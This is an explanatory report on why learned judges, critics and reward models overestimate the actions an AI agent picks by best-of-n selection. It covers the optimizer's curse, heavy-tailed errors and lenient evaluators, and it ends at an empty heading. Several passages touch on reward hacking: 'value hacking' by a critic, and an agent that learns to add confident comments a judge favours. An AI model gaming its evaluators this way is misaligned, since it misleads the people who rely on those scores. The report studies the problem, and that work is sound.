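# Overestimation when learned judges and critics choose an AI agent's actions

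## Agents, candidate actions and the models that score them

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions in an environment and reading the results. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, because the language model samples each action at random. A common remedy is to sample several candidate actions, score them with a learned model, and carry out the one with the highest score. However, the chosen action's score is too high on average, because actions the model overestimates are more likely to be chosen.

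In this report, the *generator* is the model that proposes candidate actions, and an *evaluator* is any learned model that scores or ranks them.

### The agent loop

An agent observes, proposes an action, carries it out and observes again, until it declares the task finished or runs out of time. For a coding agent, the action is typically a shell command, a piece of text that makes the computer edit a file, install a package or run tests. The observation is what the terminal then prints.

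In the plain version, the generator writes one command and the agent runs it. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the generator writes eight commands, an evaluator picks one, and the agent discards the rest. After the terminal returns its output, the generator writes eight new commands.

One run from their work is the running example. The task was to write a Python program that, among other things, replaces every name in a group of aliases with the alphabetically first one. For the group *build*, *compile*, *link*, that is *build*. The task description also contained a worked example that contradicted this rule by using *compile*. By the fourth step, the agent's program followed the rule and therefore failed the tests the agent had copied from the worked example. The eight candidates at this point included a rewrite of the program around a new guess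 at the alias rule, a short diagnostic command to check whether the worked example was wrong, and a command to trace how the program handled aliases. The evaluator was a language model that scored two commands at a time out of ten. It gave the rewrite 8 and the trace 3 in one comparison, and the rewrite 6 and the diagnostic 2 in another. The agent ran the rewrite. The final program passed eleven of twelve tests, failed the one on aliases, and earned no credit.

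An agent often can't run all eight commands and keep the best, because each command can change the machine it runs on in ways that nobody can undo. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) explains that even the isolated containers in which coding agents usually work are hard to save and restore, because background processes break when restored and replaying the same commands from the start can produce a different state. On a user's own computer, there is no spare copy. The evaluator therefore has to score commands before they are run.

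### State, policy, return and value

The terms for scoring actions come from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from reward. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines them for language-model agents. The *state* $s$ consists of the agent's instructions, the task, and each past command with its output. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the generator proposes action $a$ in state $s$.

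Rewards in these tasks are sparse. The agent receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a success twenty steps away counts for about 0.82. Discounting is a design choice, and a doubtful one for coding agents. Zainullina and colleagues found that success rose as $\gamma$ approached 1, apparently because a longer horizon kept the agent from skipping unrewarded steps such as testing.

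Two functions describe what to expect. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return when the agent continues from state $s$ under its usual policy. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ and then continues under that policy. Averaging $Q$ over the actions the generator might propose gives $V$:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

With a single success reward at the end and no discounting, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance that the task succeeds after action $a$. Suppose the agent in the example would have solved its task in half of all continuations from step four, but in 70% of those that began with the diagnostic and 20% of those that began with the rewrite. Then $V$ is 0.5, and $Q$ is 0.7 for the diagnostic and 0.2 for the rewrite. These figures are invented because a single run yields only a 0 or a 1, so measuring them would mean returning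 to step four many times. From here on, the *true value* of an action is its $Q$, whether or not anyone can measure it.

If an evaluator returned $Q$ exactly, picking the highest-scoring action would be safe. The best of eight candidates is at least as good as a random one, and by the policy improvement theorem, a policy that improves its choice this way in every state does at least as well overall as the original policy. Problems arise because every real evaluator only estimates $Q$.

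### Critics, reward models and judges

A *critic* is an evaluator trained to predict the return itself. Zainullina and colleagues trained one on 80,000 recorded attempts at software problems, each labelled 1 if it solved the problem and 0 if not. The simplest training target for a command is the final result of its attempt. This target is right on average but very noisy, since a sensible command gets a 0 if the attempt later went wrong. Another target is the critic's own estimate one step later, which is less noisy but carries over any error in that estimate. They blended the two targets using TD(λ), and a blend worked better than either target alone.

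In principle, a critic outputs a probability of success. Its errors come from noisy labels, from its own earlier estimates, and from actions unlike those in the recorded attempts. Changing the generator also causes errors, because $Q$ depends on which generator continues the work. For example, a command that leaves a repair half-finished is worth more when a strong generator continues from there.

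Developers train a *reward model* to score responses, usually using human preferences or correctness labels. To train on preferences, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to score the preferred one higher. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, the labels can record correctness instead. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps. For the last action of an attempt, $Q$ is the final reward, so a critic that scores that action does the same job as an outcome reward model. Unlike models trained on correctness labels, preference-trained models can learn errors from human preferences, because people may prefer a long or confident answer to a correct one.

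A *judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. It needs no training on the outcomes of those actions. In one prompt, Kang and colleagues define a scale from 0, for an invalid or destructive command, to 10, for a clearly decisive one, and cap the score at 2 for a command that declares the task complete without evidence. An 8 on such a scale does not mean an 80% chance of success. Kang and colleagues describe their judges' pairwise scores as "comparative ratings, not calibrated task-success probabilities". Anyone comparing a judge's score with a true value must first convert the score.

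A judge's errors come partly from the prompt and partly from failing to foresee what a command will do. In one case reported by Kang and colleagues, a judge marked down a candidate because its C code contained `'a' + s1`, which the judge called defective compared with `s1 + 'a'`, although the two expressions are equivalent. When they had a language model sort a trained judge's clear mistakes, about two thirds concerned what a command means or whether it would run. They used a stronger judge's opinion to decide what counted as a mistake, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

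Judges can score in three formats:

- **Pointwise:** the judge scores each candidate alone. Eight candidates take eight calls, and the scores must be comparable although no call saw more than one command.
- **Pairwise:** the judge compares two candidates at a time. Covering every pair among eight takes 28 calls, and a further rule turns the results into a ranking. Kang and colleagues used win rates in which a lopsided comparison counts for more, and a tournament that cut the calls to between 22 and 25.
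- **Listwise:** the judge receives all eight at once and names the best, in one call. Bhandari and colleagues used this format, and it returns a choice with no score attached.

A command's pairwise score depends on both the command itself and the one it is compared with. In the running example, the rewrite scored 8 against one candidate and 6 against another.

### Random and systematic error

Write the score as the true value plus two errors:

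$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + b(s,a) + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is *random error*. The JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement defines it as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Averaging enough repeated scores removes it. The term $b(s,a)$ is *systematic error*, which stays the same however often the scoring is repeated.

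Judges make plenty of both random and systematic errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers fifty times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority, and on one question 56% did. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes flips more likely, though eight commands from one generator in one state may well be close too. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may come from a bias toward the first or second answer, which is a systematic error.

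A judge can show that preference strongly even when its verdicts hardly vary between runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with themselves on repeated runs exceeded 0.95. When every pair appeared in both orders, one position still won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 62% with Gemini.

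Judges can also be systematically lenient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 science answers against ten-item lists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing items but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its errors were mostly in one direction and would not cancel out.

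Which part of a model's scoring error counts as random depends on what is repeated. Zhu points out that repeated samples under one prompt measure only the model's sampling noise. Rewording the prompt reveals more variation. In Yagubyan's tests, an equivalent wording changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. A critic usually returns the same number for the same input, so its whole error is systematic under re-scoring, but a second critic trained on other data would err differently. Asking again can therefore remove only part of the error. When Kang and colleagues used five responses per comparison instead of one, verifier output rose fivefold and task success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

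For choosing among candidates, whether the error varies between commands matters more than whether it is repeatable. Raising all eight scores equally doesn't change the choice, but an error that varies between commands can change which one scores highest. Both $b$ and $\varepsilon$ can vary between commands.

### Where selection happens

In the running example, the agent selects a command at each step using a form of *best-of-n*, drawing $n$ candidates and keeping the one the evaluator ranks highest. A run of 21 steps, typical for one of the agents Kang and colleagues tested, involves 168 proposed commands and 21 selections.

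An agent can also make several complete attempts and submit the one with the highest score. The evaluator then has a full record of each attempt, including test output, which should make scoring easier. But each attempt needs its own copy of the environment, and the selection comes too late to prevent a bad command within an attempt. Zainullina and colleagues combined this method with selection at each step. In their largest configuration, they used a critic to select among eight candidates at every step and then among fifteen finished attempts.

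Selection also happens during training, where it is less visible. In Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic, the target for an action is the reward plus the highest score the critic gives to any action in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$. When there are too many possible actions to list, some methods sample a few and take the highest-scoring one, as the coding agent does. Training uses only the score of the selected action, without executing the action, so any overestimate enters the critic's next round of training.

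In all these places the agent acts only on the candidates ranked first, so we should ask how accurate the evaluator is on those candidates rather than on a typical one. Zainullina and colleagues saw some sign of this problem in their own system. When the critic chose each step, its average scores for failed attempts went up, which they called "value hacking". In the running example, the agent ran the rewrite because it scored better in both comparisons. We still need to know what we can infer from a high score about an action that was chosen because of that score.

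## Why the highest score overstates the chosen action

An evaluator can be right on average about every action and still overestimate the one the agent chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and proved this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. The proof doesn't depend on who makes the estimates, so it also applies to a critic that scores eight shell commands.

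### The argument and its proof

Suppose the agent has $n$ candidate actions with true values $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$, and the evaluator gives them the scores $\hat{Q}_1,\dots,\hat{Q}_n$. Suppose also that each score is unbiased, meaning that the scores of action $i$ would average $Q_i$ over many fresh draws of the evaluator's errors. If the agent always runs the action $c$ with the highest score, then the score of $c$ exceeds its true value on average. The average excess is the *inflation*.

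Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $k$ be the action with the highest true value. Whatever the errors turn out to be,

$$\hat{Q}_c - Q_c \;\ge\; \hat{Q}_c - Q_k \;\ge\; \hat{Q}_k - Q_k.$$

The first inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than $k$, and the second because no action has a higher score than $c$. Averaged over the errors, the right-hand side is zero because the score of $k$ is unbiased, so the left-hand side is zero or more. It is positive if the errors sometimes raise another action's score above that of $k$. The proof holds for errors of any shape, including errors that are correlated or differ in size between actions.

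Unbiased scoring makes the score of a fixed action $k$ correct on average, but not the score of the chosen action $c$, because the errors help decide which action is chosen. An action's error averages zero over all occasions, but the agent takes the action only when its score is highest, and the error tends to be positive on those occasions.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by a fixed amount. For example, suppose that two commands each have a 50% chance of success and that the evaluator independently scores each at 0.6 or 0.4 with equal odds. Each score averages 0.5, but at least one is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the higher score averages 0.55. If the agent breaks ties at random, the command it runs has a score of 0.6 three quarters of the time, while the command it discards has that score only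 one quarter of the time. Overestimates and underestimates are still equally common overall, but most of the underestimates are of discarded commands.

The middle term of the proof contains a stronger result. The top score exceeds, on average, even the true value of the best action available. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, treat this excess separately from the overestimation of the selected option and from *regret*, the true value lost by not picking the best option. Inflation is the sum of the other two:

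$$\hat{Q}_c - Q_c = (\hat{Q}_c - Q_k) + (Q_k - Q_c).$$

If one command is truly the best and the agent picks it every time, both parts average zero. If all the commands are equally good, regret is zero whichever one the agent picks, so all the inflation comes from the first part.

Learned evaluators rarely satisfy the first premise for each action separately, because much of their error is systematic. However, the generator samples its commands at random, so the critic's systematic errors vary from candidate to candidate much as random errors would. If these errors average zero among candidates of the same true value, the proof still holds. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) therefore measures the overestimate by the variance of the whole error, including the part that stays the same when the evaluation is repeated. If the evaluator also scores all candidates too high, that bias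 adds to the overestimate.

General accuracy is not enough to prevent this overestimation. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined the common practice of fitting a model to past data, using it to choose a policy, and then using a model to report how much the policy will help. They showed that the reported benefit can be large and spurious even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated. This can happen because calibration is an average over many cases, and the cases an optimizer picks are not typical.

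The errors do not cancel over a long run either. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a decision maker who makes many small choices, each time taking the better-looking of two options. He explains that adding up the estimates then overstates the value of the whole plan, because each choice favours an overestimate. The same applies to an agent that makes 21 selections in a run. Gelman adds that the decisions themselves need not be bad, since the curse concerns the estimate of their value.

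Since each run ends in a single success or failure, inflation shows up only when someone compares scores with results over many runs.

### When the candidates are equally good

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all candidates have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation $s$. The highest score is then the common true value plus the largest of $n$ errors, and the inflation is

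$$\text{inflation} = m_n\, s,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. All $n$ variables fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x)\, dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. The integral has no simple formula for general $n$, but a computer evaluates it easily.

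| Number of candidates $n$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum $m_n$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 3.03 | 3.72 |

Suppose eight commands each have a 50% chance of success and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest score averages about 64%. With sixteen commands it averages 68%, and with a thousand it averages 82%, although each command still has a 50% chance of success.

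The first few extra candidates add the most inflation. Going from one candidate to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from eight to sixteen adds 0.34. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected maximum stays below $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ and approaches it as the number of candidates $n$ grows. This bound is over 60% too high for four candidates, though people often use it as an approximation. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a better one, $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$, which yields 1.43 for eight candidates and 3.24 for a thousand.

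Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case", because no evaluator could tell the candidates apart by their value. An agent may be close to this case at an uneventful step, where the generator proposes eight versions of nearly the same command.

### When some candidates are better

The overestimate shrinks as the alternatives' true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice among three alternatives with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, where the errors in the value estimates had a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the results. When $\Delta = 1$, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the chosen one by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original article. When $\Delta = 2$, the decision maker picks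 the best alternative 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21.

In practice nobody knows the gaps, so it is more useful to treat the true values as random. Suppose the candidates' true values in a given state are independent normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and the errors are independent of them with standard deviation $s$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, and the highest of $n$ scores is on average $m_n\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$ above $\mu$.

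Only part of this lead is real. A high score can come from a good action or from a favourable error, and in the normal model the two contribute in proportion to their variances:

$$E[\,Q \mid \hat{Q}\,] = \mu + \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(\hat{Q} - \mu).$$

The fraction $\lambda = t^2/(t^2+s^2)$ is the *reliability* of the scores. Since the candidates are independent, the scores of the losing actions reveal nothing further about the winner, so the formula applies to the winner as well. Measured from $\mu$, the averages are therefore:

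$$\text{chosen score} = m_n\sqrt{t^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{chosen true value} = \frac{m_n\, t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{m_n\, s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}.$$

For eight candidates with $t = s = 1$, the chosen action's score averages 2.01 and its true value averages 1.01, so half of its apparent lead is error. If $s$ stays at 1, the inflation falls as $t$ grows. It is 1.42 when the true values are all equal ($t = 0$), 1.01 at $t = 1$, 0.64 at $t = 2$ and 0.45 at $t = 3$.

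The formula for $E[Q \mid \hat{Q}]$ also explains how an unbiased evaluator can mislead. If an evaluator is unbiased, actions with a true value of 0.5 receive scores that average 0.5. But the agent needs to know the average true value of actions that score 0.8. If most candidates are worth about 0.5, many of those that score 0.8 do so because of a favourable error. Smith and Winkler recommend the Bayesian remedy of replacing each score with this conditional average, $E[Q \mid \hat{Q}]$.

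In the normal model, error makes up a share $1-\lambda$ of the lead, however many candidates are drawn. Drawing more candidates raises the chosen score and the chosen true value in the same proportion. The relevant spread is among candidates in a single state, so an evaluator may separate easy tasks from hopeless ones very well and still have low reliability among eight commands for the same task.

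Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a model of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 tasks, using some to pick the best rewrite and the rest to estimate how good it was. When they used 16 tasks for picking, the chosen rewrite's true lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Across sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the normal model predicted this percentage to within about six percentage points on average.

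The normal model gave the scores too much weight where the effects of the rewrites had heavy tails. Some rewrites were disastrous, which increased the spread of true values without making it easier to rank the good ones. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to about three points. Hu and Tang's scores came from test tasks, so the errors came mostly from which tasks happened to be in the set. A judge's errors may be less regular. The model also assumes that $s$ is the same for every action, which is doubtful for actions unlike those the evaluator has seen.

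### Errors that all candidates share

Part of the error is often common to all candidates. A judge that underestimates the task's difficulty may overrate all eight commands. In Smith and Winkler's example, the estimated values of several plans for developing one oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground.

Let the errors of any two candidates have correlation $r$, between 0 and 1. Each error then splits into a common part $C$ and a part $U_i$ of its own, both standard normal:

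$$\varepsilon_i = s\left(\sqrt{r}\; C + \sqrt{1-r}\; U_i\right).$$

The common part raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on which action wins, and over many states it averages zero. Selection can favour only the candidates' own parts, whose standard deviation is $s\sqrt{1-r}$. With equal true values, therefore,

$$\text{inflation} = m_n\, s\,\sqrt{1-r}.$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, and a correlation of 1 removes it. In the earlier example with two commands, perfect correlation means both scores are 0.6 or both are 0.4, so the higher one averages 0.5, the correct value.

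Hu and Tang compared all four rewrites with the same current instruction on the same tasks, so the errors in the rewrites' scores were substantially correlated. Error specific to each rewrite made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance. Among equally good rewrites, this would make the inflation roughly a quarter to a third smaller than if the errors were independent and the same size.

An error shared by all the actions' scores still distorts the chosen action's score. If a judge is always ten points too lenient, that score is ten points too high, in addition to the inflation from selection. This matters if the agent also uses the score to decide whether to go ahead or ask a person for help.

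Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analysed systems that average judges' scores and keep the response with the highest average. If the judges overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. If they all overrate one particular response, that response may win. When the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the average overstatement is at most the judges' average offset for the prompt plus $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of candidate responses and $v$ bounds the variance of the averaged error. This holds even if the errors of different candidates are correlated.

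### The winner's curse, regression to the mean and Goodhart's law

The *winner's curse* comes from auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971 after noticing that companies earned little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If many companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate is probably too high. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes a classroom version by Bazerman and Samuelson, who auctioned jars, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. An evaluator can likewise underestimate actions on average and still overestimate the one it ranks first.

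In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, while an agent's evaluator estimates the values of many actions. When the actions are equally good, Arbuzov's model gives the same formula for the overestimate in both cases, $m_n$ times the standard deviation of the error. Unlike the agent, though, a bidder has rivals and pays what it bids. It can protect itself by bidding below its estimate, and the right reduction depends on how many rivals it has and how they bid. Many statisticians still call the bias in any selected estimate a winner's curse, including Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) in *Inference on Winners*, and Hu and Tang follow that usage.

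*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. One everyday disappointment in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) is a second date that is less exciting than the first. People tend to arrange a second date after an unusually good first one, which was good partly because of luck. Regression also works in the other direction, since a second date after an unusually dull first one would probably be better. It happens even when nobody makes a choice. With eight equally good commands, the second-highest score is too high by $0.85s$ on average and the lowest is too low by $1.42s$. In the normal model, the optimizer's curse is regression to the mean in the special case of an agent that always acts on the highest score. Smith and Winkler's result is more general in one respect, because it holds for any fixed set of true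 values and doesn't require a population mean.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. In one, called regressional, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The tallest applicant is probably good, but not as good as their height suggests. This is the same effect as in the normal model. In another, called extremal, optimization reaches cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. In a third, called adversarial, someone manipulates the measure.

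The optimizer's curse affects even the first selection an agent makes, with a generator that has never seen the judge's scores. It does not require the judge to become less accurate on the agent's commands during training. That could happen separately if a coding agent trained for thousands of rounds on one judge's scores and learned to add confident comments that the judge likes.

The harm from Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

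## When an inflated score also means a worse choice

In the running example, the rewrite's score was too high and the rewrite was also a poor choice, but either problem can occur without the other. To find out whether the evaluator improved the choice, we need the *selection gain*, the average true value of the chosen action minus that of a candidate picked at random.

In the normal model, the selection gain and the inflation both grow with the number of candidates. Suppose the candidate commands' chances of success average 50%, and that both these chances and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With eight commands, the top score averages 70%, and the command with that score succeeds 60% of the time. With a thousand commands, the top score averages 96%, and the command succeeds 73% of the time. Choosing from a thousand commands instead of eight increases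 the average overestimate from 10 to 23 percentage points, but the agent still makes a better choice on average.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show what has to go wrong before extra candidates do harm. Rank every command the generator might write in a given state by its score, and let $g(u)$ be the average true value at quantile $u$ of this ranking. For example, $g(0.99)$ is the average true value of commands that outscore 99% of the others. The average true value of the best-scoring of $n$ candidates is then

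$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ shifts towards the top scores as $n$ grows. With 64 candidates, almost half the weight is on the top 1% of scores. Extra candidates can make the choice worse only if $g$ falls somewhere, so that some higher scores belong to worse commands.

Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true value never produce such a turn, however large they are. Large errors of this kind leave little gain from selection, but a higher score still indicates a better command. Selection can do harm only if the errors have heavier tails or depend on the candidate's quality. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where the errors were largest for the worst candidates, the evaluator ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly, yet drawing more candidates eventually made the choice worse.

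### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such errors can make a very high score worthless. Let $Q$ be the true value of a random candidate and $e$ the error in its score. Their theorem has these conditions:

- $Q$ and $e$ are independent, and $Q$ has a finite mean.
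- $e$ is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- $Q$ has a sufficiently lighter tail than $e$, so that $x^p\, P(Q>x)/P(e>x)$ tends to 0 for some $p>1$.

Then

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} E[\,Q \mid Q+e \ge x\,] = E[Q].$$

As the score threshold rises, the candidates above it become no better on average than candidates picked at random. A companion theorem for light-tailed errors shows that the average $Q$ of these candidates instead grows without bound if $P(e>x+1)/P(e>x)$ tends to 0, as it does for normal errors, and $Q$ has no upper limit.

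How strongly a high score indicates a good command depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a good command is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The good command scores 5 if its error is 4, and the bad one scores 5 if its error is 5. With standard normal errors, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the score is strong evidence for the good command. If the density of the errors instead falls as $x^{-4}$, the ratio is only 2.4. At a score of 50, it is 1.08, so the score is very weak evidence for the good command.

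An agent's chance of success cannot exceed 1, so the companion theorem does not apply to it directly. Gui and colleagues analyzed the case where the true values are bounded and the errors are independent of them. As $n$ grows, the true value of the choice approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal. If they are Laplace, with tails that fall exactly exponentially, it levels off above the average. If they are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average of a random pick, so in the limit the gain from selection is zero but not negative.

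Reaching that limit may take many candidates, so an agent that draws only eight commands may never get to the point where its choices become worse. In the simulations, when errors came from Student's $t$ distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the choice began to get worse within 512 candidates. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is still heavy-tailed in theory, the choice was still improving at 512.

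Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found only small gains, in texts that the chat model would almost never write. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors $e$ are light-tailed too, because heavy tails in $e$ would show up in the scores unless heavy tails in $Q$ cancelled them.

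But the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They give a case in which only mediocre actions have noisy scores. The errors are normal and average zero at every true value, yet nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre actions.

Later results support this concern. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. In one of the six, a Starling 7B model chose among 32 programs, and its choice was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick. The spread of the scores in the tail, measured without knowing which answers were correct, predicted these failures no better than chance, so a test for heavy tails in the scores alone is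 weak evidence that selection is safe. The tail can also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each one.

### Evaluators that accept or reject

Many evaluators only accept or reject a candidate. Unit tests work this way, as does a judge that only has to decide whether an answer is correct. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right, $\alpha$ the share of wrong candidates that the evaluator accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right candidates that it rejects. Right candidates that pass make up a share $p(1-\beta)$ of the total, and wrong ones that pass make up $(1-p)\alpha$. Therefore

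$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose the evaluator rejects 10% of correct candidates and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If half the candidates are correct, 90% of those it accepts are correct. If one in a hundred is correct, then out of 1,000 candidates it accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 99 of the 990 incorrect ones, so about 8% of those it accepts are correct.

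Drawing more candidates from the same generator does not raise this share, because the evaluator doesn't distinguish between the ones it accepts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting limits for best-of-n as n grows. If the evaluator never rejects a right candidate, the chance of choosing a right one tends to $p/(p+(1-p)\alpha)$, which is below 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. If it never accepts a wrong candidate, the chance tends to 1, and false rejections only increase the number of candidates the agent needs.

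This limits the gain but does not make the choice worse than random. In the example where one candidate in a hundred is right, the agent might draw eight and pick at random among those the evaluator accepts, or among all eight if it rejects them all. The agent would then be right 5% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice. The danger is that someone takes acceptance by an evaluator with 90% accuracy to mean a 90% chance of being right.

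Error rates of 10% would be good for a process reward model. Agrawal and colleagues list results on PRMBench, which tests whether models can recognise wrong steps in reasoning. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 69% of the wrong steps and GPT-4o accepted 42%. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26%, but rejected 48% of the correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the steps are correct, but only 14% of the complete solutions are.

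The formula also predicts that accepted answers will be less reliable on harder problems, where $p$ is lower. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and had mathematicians with doctorates check 100 accepted solutions from each group.

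| Share of accepted solutions that the checker faulted | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as judge | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With samples of 100, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but a difference as large as that between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. These figures are shares of accepted solutions, so they correspond to one minus the probability in the formula, not to $\alpha$. They also include solutions that reach the reference answer through unsound reasoning, which would not matter to someone who needs only the answer. The two judges missed more than half of what the mathematicians faulted, so measuring the problem with either judge would greatly understate it.

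Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made an earlier version of this argument about programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then checked it with a larger set of tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could match its accuracy. The share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, because programs for the easy tasks passed early, leaving the harder tasks.

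Stroebl and colleagues concluded that the best number of attempts is often below ten, though it depends on the penalty for submitting a wrong program. They scored submitting nothing as zero. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama models they tested. Those 2024 models are long out of date, and the best number may be much higher for today's models. The ceiling remains for any evaluator with false positives, but not for a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof.

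### Does noise alone make a wider search worse?

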